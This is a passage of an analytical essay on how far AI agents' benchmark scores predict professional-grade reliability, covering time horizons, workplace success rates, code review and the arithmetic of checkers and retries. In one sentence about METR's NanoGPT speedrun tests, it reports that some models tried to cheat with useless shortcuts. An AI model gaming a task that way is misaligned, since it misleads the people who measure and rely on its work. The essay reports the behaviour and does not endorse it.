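This gives a value of about 0.82 for a, so a model that was better than the professional on every task would score only about 82%. The estimate is rough, because it ignores ties and because experts would agree more often about a much better piece of work. Still, the December 2025 score of 70.9% was already close enough to 82% that a plateau soon afterwards would have been weak evidence about AI progress. OpenAI says GDPval has no upper limit, since OpenAI could replace the professionals' work with that of ever stronger models. Scores could then keep changing, but they would no longer measure how far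 a model is from a professional.

The Remote Labor Index has more room left. The odds of success show its progress better than percentages do:

| Date | Best score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.026 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 0.19 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.70 |

The odds rose about sevenfold in the first nine months and almost fourfold in the next four, so there is no sign of a slowdown. If they grew 27-fold again over the next year, as they did over the past year, the best score would be about 95%. Another year at the same pace would add less than five points, so the chart would flatten as MMLU's did.

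That projection is only an illustration, because it rests on three record scores from different setups, and with 240 projects, chance could move the latest score by about six points either way. It would be more useful to pay other freelancers to redo a sample of the projects. If the new freelancers passed 90% of the time while the best agents stayed at 60% for a year or two, the plateau would be real, but if the freelancers also passed only 60% of the time, the agents would have reached the limit of the test.

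### Which professions come first

The 41.3% figure is an average, and agents' success varies by type of project. The first successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Agents did badly where they had to look at or try out the result to know whether it worked, as in architecture and game development. On GDPval, the best models came closest to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale work, and experts usually preferred the models' software to that of human developers.

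Pay and training therefore seem to be weak guides to which professions' work agents will match first. It matters more whether the finished work is text, code or a simple image, whether the brief contains everything the agent needs, and whether the agent can check the result itself. Agents may match an architect's written reports years before they match the architect's drawings. If so, they will take over parts of many professions before they can do all of any one.

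Neither test has enough tasks to show that agents match professionals' reliability in a particular profession. The Remote Labor Index has about ten projects per category, and an agent that completed all ten would show, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate was above 74%. GDPval has five tasks per occupation, so a perfect score would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate was above 55%.

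Tests of a single kind of work can be more informative. On AA-AnalystAgent, which consists of questions about real spreadsheets and financial reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. The model gave at least one wrong answer on more than a third of the questions, even though financial analysis ought to be among the first professions within AI's reach because it involves mostly text and numbers.

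## Comparing test results with real work

The questions on AA-AnalystAgent come with the right files attached, but many accountants don't receive everything they need. A shop owner who wants a sales-tax return might write only "please do the usual for this quarter". An agent would have to find out what "the usual" means, notice that an invoice is missing, ask the supplier for it and wait for an answer. If the agent files too early, the owner may have to pay a penalty. Besides getting the figures right, the agent has to leave working papers that someone can follow next quarter.

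Researchers call these features of real work "messiness". Kwa and colleagues acknowledged five ways in which METR's tasks lack it. A program can score every task, which rules out most work that needs judgement. No other people or agents take part. Few tasks require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. Lee adds that tasks at work often depend on other tasks, that goals can change halfway through, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

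### Messy tasks in METR's own collection

Kwa and colleagues broke these differences down into 16 factors and counted how many applied to each task that takes a person a minute or more. The average task had about three, and none had more than eight. They estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result, since those tasks are closest to real work. The figure is now old because it covers only models from early 2025 and earlier. The best time horizon was then under two hours and has since grown about twentyfold. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rose at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. Messiness therefore lowered success rates without slowing their growth, at least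 on tasks with up to eight messiness factors, but nobody can tell from these tasks whether that holds at 12.

Witkin has two other complaints that affect how well METR's results apply to real work. One is that some tasks were already public, so models may have seen them in training. Witkin identified 35 families of related tasks in the part of the collection that covers most of METR's chart. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without solutions. An agent that remembers a solution will do better on the test than at work, and if newer models remember more solutions than older ones, the measured trend will also be too steep.

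The other complaint is that METR paid its human experts $50–100 an hour plus bonuses, so working slowly earned them more. However, the bonuses for speed gave them a reason to work faster. If the pay scheme made every task seem to take twice as long as it really did, all the time horizons would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be the same.

### Code that passes its tests

A program can check whether code runs correctly much more easily than whether anyone would want to maintain it. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed the code by hand, as maintainers would, and found none of it ready to use. It typically lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was badly written. Even the code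 that passed the tests needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes more work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have spent on the whole task.

METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench is a widely used test in which a model fixes reported problems in open-source software, and a program checks the fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, and METR concluded that they would reject about half of those that pass the test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to code quality and broken conventions.

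Maintainers also approved only 68% of the original human fixes, even though the projects had accepted all of them. The estimate of one half already allows for this. Human contributors normally get comments and try again, but the agents had no chance to do so. Some of their rejected changes probably needed only a few more minutes of work to be acceptable.

If maintainers rejected half of all passing code regardless of task length, the rejections would affect horizons at high success rates more than the 50% horizon. Even an agent that passed every test would have only a 50% acceptance rate, so it would have no 80% horizon.

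METR also found that the maintainers' approval rate rose roughly 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, though it regards this as only suggestive. This difference could arise even if maintainers rejected a constant share of passing code. If they always accepted half of it, a 20-point rise in the test score would add only 10 points to the approval rate.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

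The most detailed public record of agents at work comes from OpenAI, which tracks how they do on jobs that its research staff give them:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success here means that the agent finished without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI's earlier report, from September, evidently also counted tasks finished with human help, since it found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If the two reports otherwise judged tasks alike, the 13% for March would correspond to more than 26% with human help allowed.

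For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent go through the records, decide whether each task had succeeded and estimate how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. AI judges passed too much work on the Remote Labor Index, and OpenAI's agent may have done so too. However, it has the advantage of seeing what happened afterwards, such as whether the researcher used the code or complained about it.

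The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same report that appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success without help |
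|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents do well at monitoring and explaining, but badly at building things that must fit into a large existing system. Task length may explain some of this difference, because the breakdown by kind of work doesn't separate short tasks from long ones, and checking on a training run can take only a few minutes.

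OpenAI's researchers find agents with these success rates extremely useful. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a small internal poll in which 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. An expert who can recognise bad work can get a lot out of an agent that fails half the time. But TechRadar also reports that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, so a shop owner without that expertise would be much worse off.

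### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records, and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini Argon model, to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR's trend implies roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is off by a factor of more than 100 compared with Naam's estimates.

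Naam projects the 9 and 6 hours from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. The projection for OpenAI's model looks reasonable. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.84, the value that best fits METR's models, its 80% horizon is 7.7 hours.

Naam says that a large gap alone wouldn't trouble a forecaster who expects exponential growth. Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. The argument therefore depends on Naam's claim that the gap is widening. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October. If that continued, dependable work could be many years away even if METR's chart kept rising at the expected rate. Google has published figures for only one period, so the evidence for a widening gap comes entirely from OpenAI.

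Part of the gap probably comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and on METR's own software such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, a 16-minute task there would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost 5 hours. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam accepts that a tenfold difference should be expected for this reason but replies that the gaps are larger. They are, but that leaves only a factor of three or four to explain. However, OpenAI describes its figures simply as the time a human would take, and this explanation fails if its classifier estimated times for an ordinary outside programmer.

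Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards, because researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible and the agents' tools sometimes break. The size of this adjustment matters a great deal for the 80% horizon. If an agent had a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 29 minutes on clear, feasible requests, making one request in ten impossible would reduce its measured horizons to 1.9 hours and 13 minutes. If one in five were impossible, it couldn't have an 80% horizon, however good it was. It's fair to excuse an agent for failing at impossible requests, but excusing every failure on an ambiguous one is more generous, since a good employee would have asked what the request meant.

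Uncertain outcomes could move the figures in either direction. If the classifier couldn't judge 30 of every 100 tasks and 46% of the rest succeeded, the agent succeeded on somewhere between 32 and 62 tasks. The researcher may have abandoned a task with no clear outcome, or it may have gone so smoothly that nobody mentioned it again. If the uncertain share stays constant, it affects the trend in the success rate less than the level.

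Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may also come from changes in the tasks researchers give agents. If agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks writing code for running models, an employee who assigns equal amounts of both will see 52% success, while one who assigns three times as much coding as monitoring will see 39% from the same agents. For such a shift alone to raise success from 25% to 46%, monitoring would have to go from none of the work to 39% of it, so it is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

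The shift could equally hide progress. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that by May 2026 about 70% of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had requested work that would take a person more than an hour, and that requests for more than eight hours of work were growing fastest. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect. But as people come to trust an agent, they may also give it vaguer and more awkward tasks of the same length, and then its measured success will rise more slowly than its ability.

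### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's own success rates offer a rough check on the widening. Success doubled on the shorter tasks in seven months and almost tripled on the longer ones, which doesn't look like stagnation. METR's formula can turn those rates into horizons if each band counts as one typical length, about 2.8 hours for the first and 5.7 for the second. The slope can either take whatever value fits each month or stay at 0.84 throughout:

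| Horizon in OpenAI's records | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, slope fitted each month | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80%, slope fitted each month | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, slope fixed at 0.84 | 38 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80%, slope fixed at 0.84 | 7 minutes | 29 minutes | 3.5 months |

If the slope is held fixed, the workplace horizon doubles every 3.5 months, as fast as METR's latest estimate for its tests, and the gap isn't widening. If the slope is refitted each month, the 80% horizon hardly changes, which is what Naam reports. The fitted slope falls from 1.0 to 0.66 because success rose more on longer tasks, and this lowers the estimated success rate on short ones, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's chart.

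This calculation uses two success rates per month and extrapolates to much shorter tasks. Naam had OpenAI's results for short tasks and a different starting month, so the slow growth at 80% may be real. A fixed share of impossible or misunderstood requests would cause this slow growth, because those failures don't go away as agents learn to do longer work. Misunderstandings would count as failures under a professional standard, so the problem can't be dismissed as an artifact of the curve fit.

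At the 50% horizon, the gap is also smaller than Naam's headline figure. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is 16 to 18 times the workplace horizon in the table. A difference between newcomers and insiders near the top of METR's range could explain all of that gap. The claim that the gap is growing is far from secure because it rests on the 80% horizon over a few months at one company.

### Work that needs judgement

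OpenAI's records also mostly cover tasks that someone had already decided were worth doing. Choosing what to do is harder to test, because no program can check the choice and experts disagree about it. Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure this in METR's November update.

In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR's staff considered none of them useful. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, an improvement on "clearly below the bar" a year ago. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The two test-design grades, a year apart, are not enough to tell whether judgement is improving as fast as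 programming.

A more quantitative test gave a similar result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test kept only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. Other human researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model covered a little over a third of the gap between guessing and human performance. With only 92 pairs, its score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

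Agents also struggle when they have to take a vague question all the way to an answer. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers, so the agents couldn't look them up or remember them. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. An automatic check that the code ran would have missed the problem. Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail, since an agent that succeeded on three-quarters of such questions would still fail both about 6% of the time.

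Some OpenAI researchers now credit AI with helping to develop their ideas, Infobae reports. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts depend on memories of who thought of what, which are unreliable even for conversations between people.

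### Estimating the discount

A forecaster who wants to use a test to predict performance at work needs a discount, meaning the test horizon divided by the workplace horizon. Both have to come from the same models at the same success rate, and both have to measure human time in the same way. If the discount D stays constant and horizons double every T months, work lags behind the test by

T × log₂(D)

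A 33-fold discount is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months each would delay arrival by 18 months. A tenfold discount, such as the one Naam expected from differences in human time alone, would delay it by 12 months.

If the workplace horizon doubles more slowly than the test horizon, the discount grows and so does the delay. The table starts from Naam's 16 minutes at OpenAI in October 2026 and assumes that the test horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months:

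| Doubling time of the workplace horizon | Discount after one year | 80% success on eight-hour tasks at work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | Spring 2028 |
| 5 months | 63-fold | Late 2028 |
| 19 months | 215-fold | Mid-2034 |

Naam projects that the test horizon at 80% has already passed eight hours. The first row therefore shows a short delay, while the last shows one long enough to change most plans. Even in the last row, the workplace horizon still grows by more than half each year, so it does not level off.

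The discount may well grow, because the acceleration that Epoch AI found was mainly in work that a computer can check. If training improves that work faster than judgement, AI performance on jobs that need both will fall further behind its test scores. The discount could also shrink as agents get better access to company files and learn to ask questions.

To find out which is happening, an employer could save a few hundred real jobs as employees handed them over, without clarifying vague instructions or adding missing files, and run each new model on all of them. Because the jobs stay the same, changes in what people delegate can't affect the trend. The employee who wanted the work should decide whether it is usable. An insider and a newcomer should each do a sample of the jobs and record how long they take, so that the employer can compare the hours with METR's. If some outcomes remain unclear,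 the employer should calculate the success rate twice, counting them first as successes and then as failures, to give a range.

Saved jobs can't reproduce everything about the original work. A supplier who took three days to answer an email won't repeat the exchange for a test, and an agent being tested shouldn't file a second tax return with the authorities. Instead, a person can play the supplier, and a dummy filing system can record mistakes that would be irreversible in a real filing. The employer should also add new jobs each year and report their results separately, because the old jobs will gradually stop resembling current work.

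With 200 jobs of about the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, chance would shift the estimated workplace horizon by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. That is precise enough to tell the last row of the table from the first within a year. Telling the middle row from the first would probably take two years, mostly because the test horizon is uncertain, and better workplace records would not reduce that uncertainty.

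## Reaching the standard by checking and correcting

OpenAI's success rates count only the tasks that agents finished without help, and METR's tests also measure agents working alone. Professionals rarely work alone. Consultants reread urgent scans that trainees have read, and programmers read each other's code before it goes into a product. An agent that fails too often on its own could still be part of a system that meets the professional standard if something catches its mistakes.

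### What a checker changes

Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and gets 900 right. A checker then catches 80% of the bad work and wrongly rejects 5% of the good work:

| | Good jobs | Bad jobs | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Accepted | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Rejected | 45 | 80 | 64% |

The general rule is simplest in odds. If there are o bad jobs for every good one, and the checker misses a share m of the bad work and rejects a share f of the good, the odds of an error in accepted work are

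o × m ÷ (1 − f)

In the example, passing the check multiplies the odds that the work is wrong by 0.21. Passing a second, independent checker with the same error rates multiplies those odds by 0.21 again, so about 0.5% of accepted work is wrong.

For the sales-tax return, which needs 98% success, one such check lowers the success rate the agent needs to about 91%. Two independent checks lower it to about 69%, but they would reject more than a third of the returns from an agent with that success rate.

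When most of an agent's work is bad, even a good checker can accept more bad work than good. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%. At best, the judge passed every project the humans passed and rejected about 88% of the bad ones, but even then about 65% of the projects it accepted were bad.

Human checkers often catch less than 80% of errors. If they caught 60%, the rate Panko gives for spreadsheets, 4.5% of accepted work in the example would be wrong. If they caught 30%, the middle of the range for one person inspecting code, 7.6% would be wrong.

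The 125 rejected jobs still need to be dealt with. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the agent can try again. Accepted work is still wrong 2.3% of the time, and the average job takes 1.14 attempts. But if the agent always fails the same 100 jobs, each retry gives the checker another chance to accept bad work. After three attempts, 49 of the 100 bad jobs would have been accepted, and 5.1% of accepted work would be wrong. With unlimited retries, all 100 would eventually be accepted, and the error rate would return to 10%. A firm should therefore limit retries and pass jobs that keep failing the check to a person.

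### When checkers miss the same errors

The 0.5% error rate depends on the second checker catching 80% of the errors that the first one missed. If their mistakes overlap, the second check achieves much less:

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 2.4% |

With complete overlap, the result is slightly worse than with one checker, because the second catches no errors but still throws out good work.

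Checkers who work separately can miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. Suppose half of the bad jobs contain obvious errors, which each checker misses 2% of the time, and half contain subtle ones, which each misses 38% of the time. Each checker catches 80% of bad jobs overall. But two checkers together let through about seven in every 100 bad jobs, instead of the four they would let through if their misses were independent, and 0.9% of accepted work is wrong.

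An AI checker may well share blind spots with the agent it checks, especially if both run on the same model. Toloka's report that rival companies' models make the same mistakes on business tasks suggests that switching to another company's model may not help much. The size of the overlap is unclear, but an employer can measure it for one kind of job by planting one known error in each of 200 finished pieces of work and having two checkers review them separately. If each checker misses 40 errors, they should both miss about eight of the same ones by chance. If they both miss 30 of the same ones, the second checker catches only 10 of the 40 errors the first missed.

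A check that uses different information is more likely to be independent. Two readers of the same tax return could both overlook a missing invoice, but comparing reported sales with bank deposits might reveal it.

### Exact checks in mathematics

If a checker never accepts bad work, m is zero and everything it accepts is right, however often the agent fails. This matters most when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. With an exact checker, it needs 1,000 attempts on average, but the accepted result is correct. If the checker wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 bad attempts, about half of the accepted results are wrong.

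Mathematics has a nearly exact checker in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small program, tests every step against the rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had searched for it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and the result was about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct.

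Checking the proof was far quicker than finding it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two independently written checkers accepted it in about 28 minutes and 3 minutes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to contain the same bug. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The check prevents Claude's mistakes from reaching the result.

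People still had to confirm that the Lean code stated the right problem. This took little work because the library already had a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and software confirmed that the proof matched it. But an exact check of a proof doesn't cover the accompanying text. OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team under Anders Hansen found that the solution's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, so the mismatch mainly harms readers who rely on the paper.

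Errors can reach publication when much of the work lacks an exact check, as OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October shows. OpenAI withdrew three the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean rejects a proof if a wrong sign breaks one of its steps, so checking a complete Lean version of the manuscript's proof would have exposed the error before publication.

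Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawals out of 722 (0.4%) don't give an error rate, because they reflect only what someone found within a day and all three came from a single mistake.

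Most professional work can be checked exactly only in part. Software can check that a tax return adds up, but it can't check whether the owner handed over every invoice. Tests can confirm that code runs, yet METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass them. Making more attempts doesn't solve this problem. A July review of ways to measure ability (METR, 2026) cites research finding that, when models generate many answers to the same question and there is no automatic way to verify them, the usual methods of picking the best answer stop giving better results after a few hundred attempts.

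### What happened to review at software companies

At one mid-sized software company, agents produced work faster than people could check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there, whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it goes into the product. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise.

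Review changed much more. The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Combined with the growth in changes, this suggests that the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Human reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from 39%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

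The steady share of reversals is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the code was as reliable as before. A reversal happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo the whole change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold growth in all changes, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were to old code or new AI-written code. The AI reviewers may have caught as many errors as people used to, or the extra errors may not have been found yet. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the study can't show how much of the extra output AI caused.

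Human review has not declined this much everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it.

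In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affected both coding activity and finished software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. The full set of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes) by 180%, projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. In four large app stores, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

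They explain the drop-off with a model in which AI output and human effort, such as review, are poor substitutes for each other. Their estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25. If A is AI output, H is human effort and the two have equal weight, that elasticity gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from A = H = 1, doubling AI output raises total output by only 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but total output would have a limit with any weights as long as human effort stayed fixed.

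The figures fit the idea that people are the bottleneck, but they are weak evidence about reliability. Each release now has about 2.2 times as many commits behind it. The releases may be larger or better tested, or developers may be spending more commits on repairing bad code. Demirer and colleagues could infer quality only from ratings and downloads, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Even if an agent never made mistakes, a team would still have to decide what to release and find people who want it.

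Some of the checking and correcting falls to people who did not choose to use an agent. Scientific American reports that engineers are helping colleagues who have produced incomplete software with AI, and that poor AI-written submissions take up the time of open-source maintainers. A simulation in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) suggests that agents could take over part of the checking. In the simulation's cheapest teams, 61% of spending on agents went to security audits, code review and tests, and 28% to writing new features. With capable agents, human developers in the simulation spent about nine-tenths of their coding time fixing bugs.

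### Paying for retries and checks

Retries are cheap if the only cost is running the model. Redwood Research calculates from METR's data that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. Ord raises the possibility that costs are growing faster than time horizons, in which case part of the growth in horizons would reflect heavier spending.

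Checks can change the calculation completely. If attempts are independent and the check is perfect, the average cost of a correct result is

(cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ success rate

Each attempt by the agent at the sales-tax return costs $5, while an accountant charges $200. At a 50% success rate, retrying until a return passes is cheaper than hiring the accountant only if each check costs less than $95. At 90%, the limit is $175. If the checker has to go through all the records again, each check could easily cost $150. An agent that succeeds half the time would then cost $310 per correct return, most of it to pay a person to do the accounting.

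METR's expenditure horizon is a way to include such costs. METR (2026) defines it as the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. If s_A(x) is the result an agent achieves with a budget of x dollars, and s_H(x) is the result people achieve with the same budget, the expenditure horizon is the largest x for which

s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Agents often make quick progress on a small budget and then stall, while people progress more slowly but keep improving. The budget should cover everything needed for the result, including failed attempts and the computing power for experiments. A time horizon doesn't account for any of this.

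METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which costs very roughly $2,500. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. Some models also tried to cheat with shortcuts that would have been useless in practice.

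Newer models do much better. On four research tasks in *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 consistently achieved better results than human experts at lower cost, counting both the model and the computing time. The model's and experts' curves never crossed within the budgets tested, so the expenditure horizon could not be determined. These tasks have numerical scores, which makes checking relatively easy. Neither study measured people and agents working together, so they don't establish how much a human reviewer would add.

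Even when scoring is automatic, continuing one attempt may correct mistakes better than starting again. *Infrathon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks in speeding up AI software. It compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total computing time. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. Agents therefore seem able to improve on their earlier work, at least when they can measure the result.

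### What checking does to a forecast

A forecast based on the model alone can be too pessimistic about work that someone checks. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. With the slope of 0.84 that best fits METR's models, and the 80% and 5% rates from the first example, its 98% horizon would be:

| Arrangement | Horizon at 98% success in accepted work |
|---|---|
| No check | 23 minutes |
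| One check | 2.5 hours |
| Two checks that miss the same errors | 2.3 hours |
| Two independent checks | 16 hours |

Each independent check lengthens the horizon 6.4-fold. That is worth about 2.7 doublings, or ten months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

An exact check that takes little effort to run could help even more. Six independent attempts with a 50% chance each have a 98.4% chance of producing at least one success, so in principle the 98% horizon would reach the full 40 hours. But Nguyen and Fithian found that agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so the real gain would be much smaller.

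The table also assumes that the checker is as good at reviewing 16 hours of work as 23 minutes of it. Errors are harder to find in longer work, and a better agent's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Suppose the agent improves from 90% to 95% success, but the checker now catches only 60% of its errors instead of 80%. Out of 1,000 jobs, 20 bad ones would get through in both cases. The capability trend would show the agent failing half as often, but the client would notice almost no difference.

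Checking brings an agent's work up to the professional standard when it catches nearly all serious errors, takes much less effort than doing the work, and rejects few enough jobs that people can handle them. Proofs in Lean meet these conditions, and so do some calculations and software tests. If the reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning or collect the evidence again, most of the work has moved to the reviewer. A forecaster should therefore estimate the checker's catch rate and hours separately from the agent's success rate. The forecast for the model alone is still the right one for predicting when a firm can stop checking.
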